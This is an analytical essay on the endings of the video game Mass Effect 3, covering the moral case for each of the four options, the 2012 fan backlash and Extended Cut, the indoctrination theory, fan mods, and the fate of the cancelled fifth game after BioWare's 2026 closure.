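RPG Site calls choosing Destroy "a terrible act of genocide in a sense". The 1948 United Nations convention defines genocide by the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such. Shepard intends to destroy the Reapers and only foresees that the geth will die. The word therefore probably doesn't fit the geth's deaths, though that doesn't justify killing them.

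The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace back to Thomas Aquinas, is a better guide. Roughly, it permits an act that causes foreseen harm if the person doesn't intend the harm, doesn't use it as a means, and has a good enough reason. Destroy meets the first two conditions because the Reapers would die even if the geth survived.

The third condition is harder to meet. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argued that soldiers must also try to reduce the harm they foresee, even at some risk to themselves. The Catalyst has told Shepard of another way to stop the Reapers, Control, which would kill only Shepard. If Shepard believes the Catalyst, Destroy kills an allied people unnecessarily.

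The best defence of Destroy is that Shepard shouldn't trust the Catalyst enough to choose Control or Synthesis. Destroy is the only option that removes the Reapers. The other two leave them intact, and Shepard would be relying on the word of the machine that commands them. If either option goes wrong, nobody will be left to try again. This defence is reasonable, but it requires Shepard to trust the Catalyst selectively, since Shepard also has only its word that Destroy works.

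The Catalyst says plainly that the weapon's blast will target all synthetics, but one argument on TV Tropes is that it targets Reaper code. That would explain why it kills EDI, who contains technology from Sovereign, and any geth still alive, who have received Legion's upload. It would also explain how Shepard, whose implants are not Reaper technology, can survive.

Destroy may also kill whatever is left of the people the Reapers harvested, perhaps from thousands of civilizations. The Reapers say they preserve these people's minds, but the evidence is thin, so this is a weaker objection to Destroy than the deaths of EDI and the geth, whom Shepard knows.

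Admiral Hackett, who commands the human fleets, narrates the epilogue. The game scholar Jesper Juul reproduced Hackett's speech in *Why You should Never Ask for a New Ending* and called the writing "sort of terrible" because of its clichés. The speech also has a moral problem, because Hackett honours those who "fought and died alongside us" without mentioning the geth or EDI, who may have fought beside Shepard and then died because Shepard fired the weapon.

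Destroy also doesn't stop people from building new machines, as the Catalyst warns. Another argument on TV Tropes is that Destroy does solve this problem, because the survivors keep the plans for the Crucible and could use it on any machines that threaten them. This would only work if a hostile machine species let its enemies build an enormous device and connect it to the relays, and each use would also kill every friendly machine.

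A simpler answer is that this time survivors will remember. The quarians, if they are alive, still know how the Morning War began and, in some playthroughs, how the second war ended. They could do better next time, although they would be starting again without the geth, the only machines that had ever forgiven them.

### Control

Shepard can instead take hold of a terminal and replace the Catalyst. The process dissolves Shepard's body, but the Catalyst says Shepard's thoughts and memories continue. The Reapers leave Earth, repair the relays and help rebuild. The geth and EDI survive unchanged.

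Shepard narrates the Control epilogue. The speech and the temperament of the guardian Shepard becomes depend on whether the player was mostly Paragon or Renegade. One picture shows Reapers standing watch over a restored London, where a few weeks earlier they had been feeding residents into processor ships.

Control doesn't commit Shepard to the Catalyst's theory either, but the Reapers' new ruler could still act on that theory by turning them on any machines that threatened organic life.

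One objection to Control is that nobody could check Shepard's power. Shepard needed the galaxy's combined fleets and the Crucible to get into a position to stop the Reapers once. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree if somebody has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it. On his view, Shepard's command of the Reapers would make the galaxy less free even if Shepard ruled kindly.

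The ruler that Control creates may not be Shepard, because copied minds in this setting do not reliably preserve the original. The Catalyst says that the new being will be aware of humans but will lose its connection with them, and it will have a very long time to change. The Leviathans gave great power to a machine they trusted and could not stop it when they disagreed with it. Control repeats that mistake, although the new machine starts out with better intentions.

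Control could get rid of the Reapers without killing the geth or EDI. The Catalyst says that the Reapers will be Shepard's to direct "as you see fit", so the new ruler could have them repair the relays and then fly into the nearest star. But the epilogue doesn't show this happening. The plan also depends on the new being still wanting to give up its power once it has it, and people who meant to hold absolute power only for a short time have often kept it.

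Control may also wrong the Reapers. If they are persons, commanding them amounts to slavery, but the Catalyst already commands them. Shepard would take over that control and could free them, though doing so might be a very bad idea.

The Illusive Man had always wanted to control the Reapers, and Shepard says that he was right after all. The Catalyst agrees that the Reapers can have a new master, but not the Illusive Man, because they already controlled him. He may also have been wrong that control was possible when he sought it, since the Catalyst says that the Crucible created new possibilities, and the Crucible docked only after he died. Even if control worked perfectly, it would not justify his experiments on refugees, and Shepard didn't need the results.

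### Synthesis

To choose Synthesis, Shepard jumps into the Crucible's beam and dies. The energy spreads through the galaxy and makes every living thing partly organic and partly synthetic. The Reapers stop the harvest, repair the relays and share what they know about lost civilizations. EDI and the geth survive, and EDI narrates the epilogue. When the crew step out of their crashed ship, EDI and Joker embrace.

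Synthesis requires Shepard to accept more of the Catalyst's claims than any other option. Such a drastic change is justified only if synthetics tend to rebel against their makers and the conflict threatens all life. The Catalyst also explains the conflict by claiming that organics seek perfection through technology while synthetics seek it through understanding, and concludes that giving each side what it lacks will bring peace.

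The games contain plenty of evidence that being alike doesn't bring peace. Quarians killed quarians over the geth, the Protheans conquered other organic species, and the Illusive Man's human soldiers fight other humans. The heretics are the strongest evidence against the Catalyst's argument, because geth understood one another about as well as anyone could and still split over the Reapers.

The Catalyst has a better argument, which is that people build dangerous machines to exceed their own limits. If Synthesis removed those limits, nobody would need to build synthetics. This is at least a reason to expect fewer wars between makers and machines. The changed people could still fight each other over something else, or might build a machine out of curiosity.

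The most serious problem with Synthesis is consent. The Catalyst says that it tried something similar before and failed because organics were not ready, and that Synthesis cannot be forced. It then tells Shepard, "You are ready. And you may choose it." Shepard may be ready, but jumping into the beam also alters the bodies of trillions of people who were never asked. When Shepard protests that nobody should decide this for everyone, the Catalyst asks why not and points to Shepard's implants. But those implants are not evidence that anyone else would want to be changed.

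A defender of Synthesis can answer that none of the options involves consent. The geth don't agree to die in Destroy, and nobody elects the ruler in Control. Most geth would presumably rather be changed than killed, which is a decent argument for preferring Synthesis to Destroy. The argument is weaker against Control, which doesn't alter anyone's body.

The Catalyst also says that Synthesis is now inevitable. If so, there is less reason to impose it, because people could reach it in their own time once the Reapers are stopped.

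How people feel after Synthesis can't settle the matter. EDI speaks warmly of the new world, but the pulse has changed her too, and rewritten heretics would presumably approve of their rewriting. Synthesis may not change anyone's opinions, but it must affect minds somehow, since the Catalyst promises organics perfection and synthetics a new understanding. Neither Shepard nor the player learns how much it affects them.

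Nobody explains how Synthesis works, either. The Catalyst speaks of "a new... DNA", but the geth are software and have no DNA to rewrite. When asked how Shepard's energy can help, it says the beam will disperse "the essence of who and what you are". The starships in the series also rely on an impossible substance to fly, but the codex sets out rules for it, so players can work out what a ship can do. Synthesis has no such rules, so players can't judge whether it could do what the Catalyst promises.

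The Catalyst has good reason to prefer Synthesis, which would finally complete the job its makers gave it. The Reapers would survive, along with whatever they have preserved. Its stake in the outcome doesn't prove that the offer is a trick, but Saren also believed in a union of flesh and machine because a Reaper had put the idea in his mind. Windows Central's *Mass Effect 3's ending revisited* describes a fan theory, which BioWare never intended, that a Shepard who picks Synthesis or Control falls for the same temptation that corrupted Saren and the Illusive Man.

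### Refusal

In the original game, if the player took more than two minutes to decide, the Reapers destroyed the Crucible and the player lost. The Extended Cut added refusal as an ending, which the player reaches by having Shepard reject the choice in conversation or shoot at the Catalyst.

In the transcript of the refusal scene, Shepard claims to fight for everyone's freedom and "the right to choose our own fate". The Catalyst replies, "So be it. The cycle continues." The Reapers then win the war and kill or harvest Shepard, the advanced species, EDI and any remaining geth.

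The scene then moves about 50,000 years ahead, to one of the time capsules that Liara buried on several planets. In her recording, she says that her people built the Crucible but that it didn't work, although nobody actually fired it. After the credits, an adult tells a child that the people in the archives fought a terrible war "so we wouldn't have to", and that their information is the reason for the present peace.

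By refusing, Shepard rejects the Catalyst's right to set the terms, but the harvest goes ahead as planned. The later civilization also received the blueprints of the Crucible. If it used the Crucible to beat the Reapers, which the scene doesn't make clear, somebody there probably had to make the choice that Shepard refused.

Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of refusing such terms in 1973. In his example, a traveller named Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty people. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim kills one himself. Williams thought a moral theory based only on the number of deaths misses something, because it matters that Jim himself would be the killer. But he also thought Jim should probably accept. Shepard's case for refusing is much weaker, because everyone Shepard hopes to protect will die anyway.

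The speech about freedom has a similar problem. The soldiers dying outside the Citadel have not chosen to lose on principle, and Shepard decides their fate as completely by refusing as by choosing. Distrust would be a better reason to refuse, if Shepard thought that every option was a trap worse than extinction, such as an eternity under Reaper control. But Shepard doesn't say this, and Destroy would be an odd trap for the Catalyst to set.

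BioWare gave players little reason to choose refusal. The ending doesn't unlock the achievements that the others do, and RPG Site calls it technically a game over. A commenter at the culture site Overthinking It complained that it carries no narrative weight and amounts to "I told you so". Many stories present choosing to die free as admirable, but here Shepard gets only about four sentences before everyone loses.

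### What the writers intended and what they dropped

Chris Hepler, who wrote EDI in the third game and maintained the setting's lore, told TheGamer in 2021 that none of the options is "perfectly moral" or right for everyone. He said Destroy may not solve the problem of AI, Control rewards the Reapers, and Synthesis violates the bodily autonomy of everyone in the galaxy. He thought this part of the ending worked.

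Hepler is right that a hard choice shouldn't have a perfect answer, but players can accept that and still object to how the game set up this one. A dilemma is most interesting when people know what they would give up with each option, and here that depends on a machine nobody understands. Hepler himself said the ending relied on "space magic", which the project's leaders had embraced from the start.

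He had wanted a weapon with a physical explanation. Inspired by Nancy Kress's novel *Probability Moon*, he imagined a Crucible that used the strong nuclear force to make heavy atoms give off deadly radiation. Flesh is mostly light atoms, so people at a safe distance from machinery would live. Reapers, husks and Shepard would die because their organic parts sit right next to heavy metals. He and another writer, Ann Lemay, settled on niobium as the likely cut-off, partly because it can turn blue, like the glow of the husks.

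Hepler's idea would have put every crew in the fleet at risk, and TheGamer asks what would have become of EDI. The answer might have depended on which elements her parts contained. Iron, copper and silicon are lighter than niobium, while tin and gold are heavier, so allies with some warning could perhaps have moved geth programs into safer hardware. That would have given players a problem to solve, which Destroy doesn't. Hepler used some of the science for a gun but never pitched the idea itself. He worried about borrowing too much from Kress, and the leaders had approved the three options before he finished his second codex entry on the Crucible.

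BioWare considered several other endings. In one, the Illusive Man turned into a Reaper creature for a final fight. In another, Shepard found a Reaper queen trapped in the Citadel and had three ways of dealing with her. Matt Rhodes, a concept artist, imagined a Shepard who willingly accepted Reaper technology and ended up facing a former companion, as Saren had faced Shepard. According to Prima Games' *Mass Effect 3 ending*, Mac Walters described a version of the last conversation in which Shepard could ask many more questions. He and Casey Hudson shortened it to keep it "high level". The Extended Cut later gave players some answers.

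Den of Geek's *Mass Effect 3 Alternate Endings Show What Could Have Been* says that one popular alternative ending was probably never settled enough to have been cut. The same seems true of Drew Karpyshyn's plan to lure the Reapers into the relays and blow up the network. In TechRadar's *Mass Effect 3's original ending sounds much better than what we got*, he calls the ideas "very rough" and says one difficulty was what to do in the next games, since the explosion would have isolated every civilization.

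That plan closely resembles the plot of Dan Simmons's *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), a novel that critics have compared with the ending BioWare used. In the novel, gates called farcasters link humanity's worlds. A group of AIs gave humanity the gates and is using them to destroy it. Humanity's leader has the whole network blown up, which kills or strands millions of people, but the species survives.

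In *Mass Effect 3 and the Ethics of Revolutionary Choices*, published by Overthinking It, John Perich uses the novel to defend the original ending. The relays brought trade and peace, but they were also the Reapers' trap. Perich argues that if the system itself is killing people, the only solution is to smash it, and that this will never feel like a reward. To show how terrible such a decision is, he imagines someone who has a button that will kill a billion people and knows for certain that humanity will die out unless they die first.

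The comparison captures how bleak the first version was. But one of Perich's readers asked why the relays must also be destroyed if Shepard has already killed, tamed or merged with the Reapers. In Simmons's novel, blowing up the network defeats the enemy, whereas in the game the relays break as a side effect of carrying the pulse. Perich's button also fits the Catalyst better than it fits Shepard, since it is the Catalyst who kills billions because of a forecast.

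BioWare didn't share this reading. In Computerwoche's *Mass Effect 3 Gets Expanded Ending Sequence; Available June 26*, Hudson says that some players feared the whole galaxy would starve, and that this was never the intended message. The Extended Cut made the relays repairable, so the ending became kinder but less like the revolution Perich defends.

### What players chose

BioWare published figures on the ending in November 2021, after the remaster came out. Destroy was the most popular choice at 45%, followed by Synthesis at 30%, Control at 17% and refusal at 8%, according to Dygas (2021) in *Player Choices in Mass Effect*. Slightly more players chose to leave the Reapers in existence, through Control or Synthesis (47%), than to destroy them, although Push Square reported that "most players" chose Destroy.

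In BioWare's July figures for the same remaster, the geth survived the war on Rannoch for about 91% of players, which makes the 45% result for Destroy more uncomfortable. Even if the other 9% all chose Destroy, they would account for only 9 of the 45 percentage points. If the two sets of figures cover roughly the same players, at least 36% of them killed geth they had earlier allowed to live.

Some of these players probably distrusted the Catalyst, and others wanted the one ending in which Shepard might survive, so their choice doesn't necessarily mean they thought geth lives counted for little. Attachment to a machine could lead players to choose differently. One Push Square reader, who named EDI as a favourite character, chose Synthesis in both the original and the remaster. The figures also don't show how many players had too low a score to see every option, or how many refused by accident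 when they shot at the Catalyst to see what would happen.

| Option | Shepard | Reapers | Geth and EDI | What Shepard accepts from the Catalyst | Main objection | Players, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy | Dies, or may survive with a high score | Die | Die | None of its premises | It kills allies whom another option would spare | 45% |
| Control | Body dies; mind continues as a machine | Obey Shepard | Survive unchanged | At most, that someone should stand guard | Nobody can check the new ruler | 17% |
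| Synthesis | Dies | Survive and help to rebuild | Survive, partly organic | That conflict is otherwise inevitable and comes from difference | It changes everyone without asking them | 30% |
| Refusal | Dies | Win, but a later civilization lives in peace | Die in the harvest | Nothing, though the harvest continues | Everyone else pays for Shepard's principle | 8% |

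## The backlash against the ending and what followed

*Mass Effect 3* came out on 6 March 2012 to mostly excellent reviews. Many players reached the ending within days and hated it. Aaryn Flynn, BioWare's general manager, recalled in 2016 that the complaints started about a week after launch and spread very fast. These players had seen the original, shorter ending, in which the Catalyst barely explains itself and the player never learns what happens to the galaxy afterwards.

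### From release to the Extended Cut

By the middle of March, a campaign called Retake Mass Effect was demanding a better ending. Its supporters raised about $80,000 in less than two weeks for Child's Play, a charity that gives toys and games to children's hospitals. The donations made it harder to dismiss them as spoilt. But some donors thought they were paying for a new ending and wanted refunds, and the drive soon stopped. Other protesters sent BioWare cupcakes, 400 of them according to *Fani Mass Effect chcą uratować serię. Wysłali EA... babeczki* (Petryszyn, 2026). The cupcakes all tasted the same but had red, blue or green icing, like the blasts in the three endings.

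One player complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, that BioWare had not delivered the game it promised. Marjorie Stephens of the Better Business Bureau, a private organization with no enforcement power, largely agreed. She thought it was false to advertise that players' decisions would completely shape the outcome. In June, the UK's Advertising Standards Authority decided that the advertising had not misled people. It found the endings disappointing but different enough, since people would expect a game to have a limited number of outcomes.

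Stephens took "completely" literally, while the British regulator asked what an ordinary buyer would understand by it. The regulator's test is a fairer way to judge an advertisement, since no game could meet the literal one. But BioWare had made more specific promises elsewhere. Before release, Casey Hudson told the magazine *Game Informer* that players wouldn't be able to say whether they "got ending A, B, or C", though most players could.

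Hudson at first defended the ending, as did Jessica Chobot, who played a reporter in the game and later apologized for her tone. By 16 March, Hudson and Chris Priestly, who handled fan relations at BioWare, were assuring players that the team was listening. Ray Muzyka, one of the studio's founders, then announced that BioWare would respond and wanted to balance the story's artistic integrity with fans' requests. On 5 April, BioWare promised a free expansion of the ending. It released the Extended Cut for most platforms on 26 June, 16 weeks after the game.

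### What players objected to

Hudson had conceded that players needed more closure and answers, so BioWare set out to explain the existing ending rather than write a new one. That decision limited which complaints the studio could address.

Many players felt that their choices had made no difference. The series had recorded their decisions over three games, and the ending converted most of them into points towards the military score that determines which options the Catalyst offers. Some decisions even have no net effect on the score, such as the fate of the heretics when a player brings both the geth and the quarians to Earth.

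BioWare could never have written an ending for every possible history. If 20 yes-or-no decisions each changed the ending independently, there would be 2²⁰ endings, or just over a million. In Kenneth Shepard's interview *BioWare Writer Reflects On Mass Effect And Dragon Age's Series-Spanning Choices* (2026), Trick Weekes, who wrote for both series, calls designing around players' choices "a deal with the devil". Players react powerfully when they feel they made something happen, and then they expect it every time. Players also assumed that *Mass Effect*'s promise about choices covered *Dragon Age*, BioWare's fantasy series, although that team had never planned to carry everything over.

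The studio's best defence was that choices had consequences throughout the third game. The war on Rannoch can end in three very different ways, depending partly on what Shepard did years before. This is true, but it makes the last conversation stranger, because the Catalyst gives the same speech whether Shepard made peace there or let the geth die. Even without more endings, a few lines of dialogue acknowledging players' choices would have helped a lot.

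The Extended Cut added epilogues that show different companions, species and worlds depending on the player's earlier choices, so those choices now have visible consequences after the ending. They still don't affect what the Catalyst believes, and they have very little effect on what it offers.

Players also complained that the three endings looked alike. In the first version, all three used much of the same footage, showing a wave of coloured energy, the relays breaking and Shepard's ship crash-landing on an unknown planet. The options differed greatly in principle, but players had to imagine how. The Extended Cut mostly fixed this by giving each option its own narrator and images of the galaxy.

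It also supplied the missing aftermath. Players had spent about a hundred hours with the characters and wanted to know who lived. They also wondered what would happen to the fleets at Earth now that the relays home were broken, especially since quarians and turians can't eat human food. Jacqueline Burgess and Christian Jones, who studied players' comments for a 2017 article on the controversy in the *Bulletin of Science, Technology & Society*, traced much of the anger to players' attachment to the characters and their loss of agency at the end. If they are right, some players would have forgiven a good deal about the ending had it included a proper goodbye.

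In *Arrival*, an exploding relay had wiped out a whole star system, so players reasonably concluded that breaking every relay would kill nearly everyone Shepard had just saved. Companions who had been fighting in London also stepped out of the crashed ship with no explanation of how they got aboard. The Extended Cut addresses both plot holes by damaging the relays instead of destroying them and adding a scene in which the ship collects the wounded before Shepard reaches the beam.

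The Extended Cut left one plot hole unexplained. The Catalyst says that the Citadel is part of it, yet in the first game Sovereign needed Saren and an army of geth to open the station's relay. If the Catalyst was there all along, it could presumably have opened the relay itself.

The remaining complaint was that the Catalyst's claim about created minds contradicted what the games had shown of the geth and EDI. The Extended Cut could not resolve this complaint by explaining more, because players already understood the claim and thought it was wrong.

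This helps explain the mixed reception. Joe Juba of *Game Informer* called the additions a "substantial improvement", while Paul Tassi of *Forbes* thought they were "too little, far too late". The player who had complained to the Federal Trade Commission was satisfied. The additions gave players the aftermath they had wanted, but also gave more dialogue to the Catalyst, which some players disliked.

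Some critics were also disappointed that the game has no big final fight. The last enemy is a Marauder, an ordinary Reaper soldier whom Shepard shoots on the way to the beam. Fans named him Marauder Shields, after the label above his health bar, and joked that he had died trying to protect Shepard from the ending.

### The indoctrination theory

Other fans argued that the ending isn't real. According to the indoctrination theory, the Reapers have been influencing Shepard's mind since an encounter with a Prothean beacon early in the first game. In this reading, everything after Harbinger's beam knocks Shepard down in London is a hallucination, and the final choice decides whether Shepard gives in to the Reapers.

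The theory has a fair amount of evidence behind it:

- **The boy.** No other character ever speaks to the child whose form the Catalyst takes, so he may have existed only in Shepard's mind.
- **The dreams.** Shepard has nightmares about the boy, with dark figures and whispering voices. The codex lists ghostly presences and voices among the symptoms of indoctrination.
- **The exposure.** In *Arrival*, Shepard lies unconscious for about two days near the artifact that had indoctrinated Amanda Kenson.
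- **The last breath.** Only Destroy can end with someone in Shepard's armour breathing in the rubble, which could be Shepard waking up in London.

On this reading, Destroy is the only choice that would break the Reapers' hold on Shepard. The game colours Destroy red, which it had used for ruthless decisions, and Control blue, which it had used for kind ones. Believers say the Reapers chose these colours to steer Shepard away from Destroy, and invented the threat that it would kill the geth and EDI to make it look monstrous. In this theory, Control and Synthesis are the temptations that had already caught the Illusive Man and Saren, respectively.

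This reading also removes the conflict between the Catalyst's argument and the rest of the story. If the argument is propaganda, it only has to persuade a tired soldier, and the Reapers can leave out Rannoch because they would rather Shepard forgot about it. The trilogy would then be warning players against people who say that war with machines is inevitable, which is a more satisfying reading of the theme than the official one.

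Chris Hepler, the writer who defended the ending's hard choice, denied that BioWare had intended the theory. He said "we didn't write that" and that nobody had raised the idea in staff meetings. He agreed that the ending feels "trippy", but said this was only because Shepard is close to death. He still liked the theory and was happy for fans to write stories and make modifications based on it.

Believers in the indoctrination theory can point to a sequence that BioWare abandoned. Geoff Keighley's *The Final Hours of Mass Effect 3* (2012), an account of how the studio made the game, describes a sequence in which the player would have lost control of Shepard to the Reapers. The team dropped it because it was hard to combine with the dialogue system. Somebody at BioWare had therefore thought about indoctrinating Shepard, but a scene in which Shepard briefly loses control is weak evidence that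 the studio planned to make the last half-hour of the trilogy a dream.

The Extended Cut weakened the theory more than Hepler's denial did. It shows the galaxy being rebuilt after Control and Synthesis, and a civilization tens of thousands of years later after refusal. It is hard to see why a dying Shepard would hallucinate any of that. The theory also leaves the story without an ending, because if Shepard wakes up in London, the Reapers are still winning and nobody has fired the Crucible.

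I would put less weight on the smaller clues that fans collected.

If the ending is a dream, every continuity error in it can be read as a sign of dreaming, so no mistake by the writers could count against the theory.

### Whether players could demand a new ending

The protest led to a dispute about who gets to decide how a game ends. Ken Levine, the creator of *BioShock*, said the campaign made him sad and predicted that players would be disappointed if they got the ending they asked for. Other commentators worried that BioWare would set a bad precedent by giving up its vision under pressure. Jesper Juul opposed such requests in an essay titled *Why You should Never Ask for a New Ending*.

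On the other side, Stephen Totilo of Kotaku was glad that BioWare was open to revising its work. Erik Kain argued in *Forbes* that the episode might be healthy for the industry. Critics had been calling the protesters entitled, and Kain accepted the word, saying players are entitled to good games.

The two camps were partly arguing about different things. Asking an author for another ending doesn't violate anyone's integrity, since the author can say no. Arthur Conan Doyle killed Sherlock Holmes in 1893 and gave in to his readers about a decade later, and few people now wish he had refused. A closer precedent is *Fallout 3*, whose makers released an expansion in 2009 that let players continue past an unpopular ending. The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission was different because it sought legal action. If it had succeeded, studios would have had good reason to promise less and perhaps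 to make less ambitious games.

The argument from broken promises is strong, but it supports a refund rather than a new ending. Someone who buys a product that doesn't match its description can usually expect their money back. That doesn't oblige the seller to make the product the buyer had imagined, and players had imagined many different endings.

A better argument for the protesters is that BioWare was making a game. Weekes says that in a film the hero meets the villain, whereas in a game "we meet the bad guy". Players who have spent three games deciding what sort of person Shepard is have some grounds to object when Shepard suddenly accepts a speech that their Shepard would have disputed. Those grounds are limited, because BioWare wrote every line that any Shepard could say. But the players' part in shaping Shepard explains why they felt robbed in a way that a novel's readers seldom do.

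Readers of the website Consumerist voted EA, the game's publisher, the worst company in America in 2012 and 2013, and some commentators attributed this partly to the ending. In 2018, Lucy O'Brien of IGN wrote that campaigns like Retake Mass Effect had changed how consumers influence developers. James Davenport of PC Gamer thought that the ending had received an "inordinate" amount of criticism and that this drew attention away from everything the game did well.

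### Endings that fans made themselves

Since BioWare never replaced the ending, some fans did it for themselves with modifications, or mods, which change the files of the PC version.

The Happy Ending Mod, by the modder Audemus, removes the conversation with the Catalyst. Destroy becomes the only ending, but it no longer kills the geth or EDI, Shepard survives, and the relays stay intact. A version for the remastered trilogy followed in 2022. Players can combine it with the Citadel Epilogue Mod, which moves the party from the *Citadel* expansion to a year after the war. Priority: Earth Overhaul leaves more of the original in place. It reworks the battle for London, adding scenes and letting the player fight beside the geth, who are hard to find there in the official game.

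Audemus kept the Catalyst's explanation as a codex entry. Shepard no longer has to answer it, and players who never open the codex won't know that anyone made the argument. For those players, the peace on Rannoch is the last part of the game that deals with the conflict between makers and machines.

The mod's drawback is that the player no longer gives anything up. Hepler had wanted a choice with no perfect answer, but players can now choose Destroy and save every friend. Levine's prediction still looks too pessimistic, though, because people were installing a fan-made happy ending ten years later and seemed to enjoy it.

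### How the later games dealt with the endings

The endings left three different galaxies for a sequel to follow: one without Reapers, one guarded by Reapers and one in which everybody is partly a machine. *Andromeda* (2017) avoided the problem by moving to another galaxy. Its colonists set out before the Reapers invade and travel for some 600 years, so they never learn how the war ended.

In answers to fans that Kotaku reported in November 2026, Catherynne Valente, a novelist who worked on the cancelled fifth game, confirmed that the problem of the endings was one reason *Andromeda* took place where it did. She spent a "very long and laborious time" on the same problem for the fifth game, which BioWare had named *Mass Effect: Universe*. The team wanted every player to feel that their choice had counted, without favouring one kind of player over another, and still needed to tell a coherent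 story.

Many fans thought that BioWare should declare Destroy the official ending. Valente replied that she felt as strongly about Synthesis as they did about Destroy. BioWare's figures support her caution, since 55% of players of the remaster chose an ending other than Destroy. She said that the team had settled on several solutions that worked together, but a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing them. GamesRadar+'s *Mass Effect Universe would "clean up" Mass Effect 3's endings* (2026) also reports her warning that the game was very unfinished and its details could have changed.

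Romain Toutain, the technical director, gave a little more detail in a French video stream that Kotaku reported. He said that the game took account of all the choices in the earlier games. Players could have connected their saved files to create something like parallel universes, which was one reason for the title, though he said this was a simplification.

Everything else about the story comes from leaks. The main source is a YouTuber, Dantics, who says he belonged to a group of players who gave BioWare feedback during development. Kenneth Shepard (2026), in *New Mass Effect 5 Leak Explains How It Was Going To Deal*, could not verify this, but a separate source told him the information was accurate. IGN also backed up some of it, according to GamesRadar+'s *Mass Effect Universe supposedly featured "Hitman-style freedom"* (2026). EA has not confirmed a trailer that also leaked, but the Bloomberg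 reporter Jason Schreier vouched for it, as McMullen (2026) notes in *A Mass Effect 5 trailer has leaked, alongside alleged story details*.

According to the leak, the game was set 600 years after the third and had no official ending to build on. An alliance of humans, krogan and batarians was in a three-way cold war with the geth and a bloc of the old Council species. The player, a covert agent, had to find out who was stirring up the conflict.

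The long gap would have made the endings easier to reconcile. If Shepard had taken control of the Reapers, they would be obsolete machines by then. If Shepard had chosen Synthesis, people would have merged with technology centuries earlier than in the other histories, where implants had since become common. If Shepard had chosen Destroy, the commander would be long dead but still famous.

This is ingenious, but it solves the problem by making the choice matter less, which is what players complained about in 2012. Merging all life with machines is a far greater change than getting implants early. Toutain's description suggests the finished game would have done more than the leak implies, so it would be unfair to judge BioWare's solution on the leak alone.

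The geth are the hardest part to explain. The Catalyst says that Destroy kills all synthetics, yet in the leaked plot the geth are a great power, with no explanation of how they could exist after that ending. Either some of them survived or somebody rebuilt them. Rebuilding them would confirm the Catalyst's warning that people will always make new synthetics, but not that synthetics always rebel, because the leaked plot puts the geth in a three-way standoff between states, with organic powers on the other two sides and an outsider encouraging the conflict.

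### The closure of BioWare

EA closed BioWare and cancelled the game on 21 October 2026. In a memo that Fisher (2026) quotes in *EA is Shutting Down BioWare*, two executives wrote that a small team had been working on early development and that EA would not continue it. Dantics claims that the game was much further along than the executives implied. Valente, who had worked on the game, described it as very unfinished, which is closer to EA's account.

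No report blames the ending of the third game for BioWare's closure. Gamereactor points to the $55 billion buyout that took EA private in August and left it with about $18 billion of debt and roughly $1.8 billion in annual interest. EA reportedly promised investors $700 million in annual savings. It cut about 400 jobs in October, around 50 of them at BioWare. In *Video game developer BioWare shuts down, next 'Mass Effect' canceled*, Ortutay (2026) also mentions the failure of the online shooter *Anthem* and the disappointing response to *Andromeda* and *Dragon Age: The Veilguard*.

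Fans responded with another campaign. The *#SaveMassEffect* petition asks EA to either fund more games or license the series to another studio. McMullen counted more than 110,000 signatures on 24 October, and VGC's *'Save Mass Effect' petition cracks 200,000 signatures* (2026) reports that the total had passed 200,000 two days later. Kotzer's *Mass Effect Fans Send Protest Cupcakes To EA In Tribute To Movement* (2026) reports that supporters also bought billboards and approached lawmakers. On 13 November, they delivered twelve cupcakes to EA's offices in California to commemorate the 400 sent to BioWare. Petryszyn writes that the reception staff had heard of the campaign and accepted the cakes.

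The new campaign asks for much more than the old one did. In 2012, BioWare still had the team that made the game, and the studio needed less than four months to extend the ending. EA would now have to rebuild a studio or give up a series it owns. Valente doubts EA will sell the series, according to GAMINGbible's *Mass Effect 5 hopefuls urged to 'hold the line'* (2026), and she expects any new owner would start from scratch, without her team's answer to the endings. She told fans to keep trying and prove her wrong.
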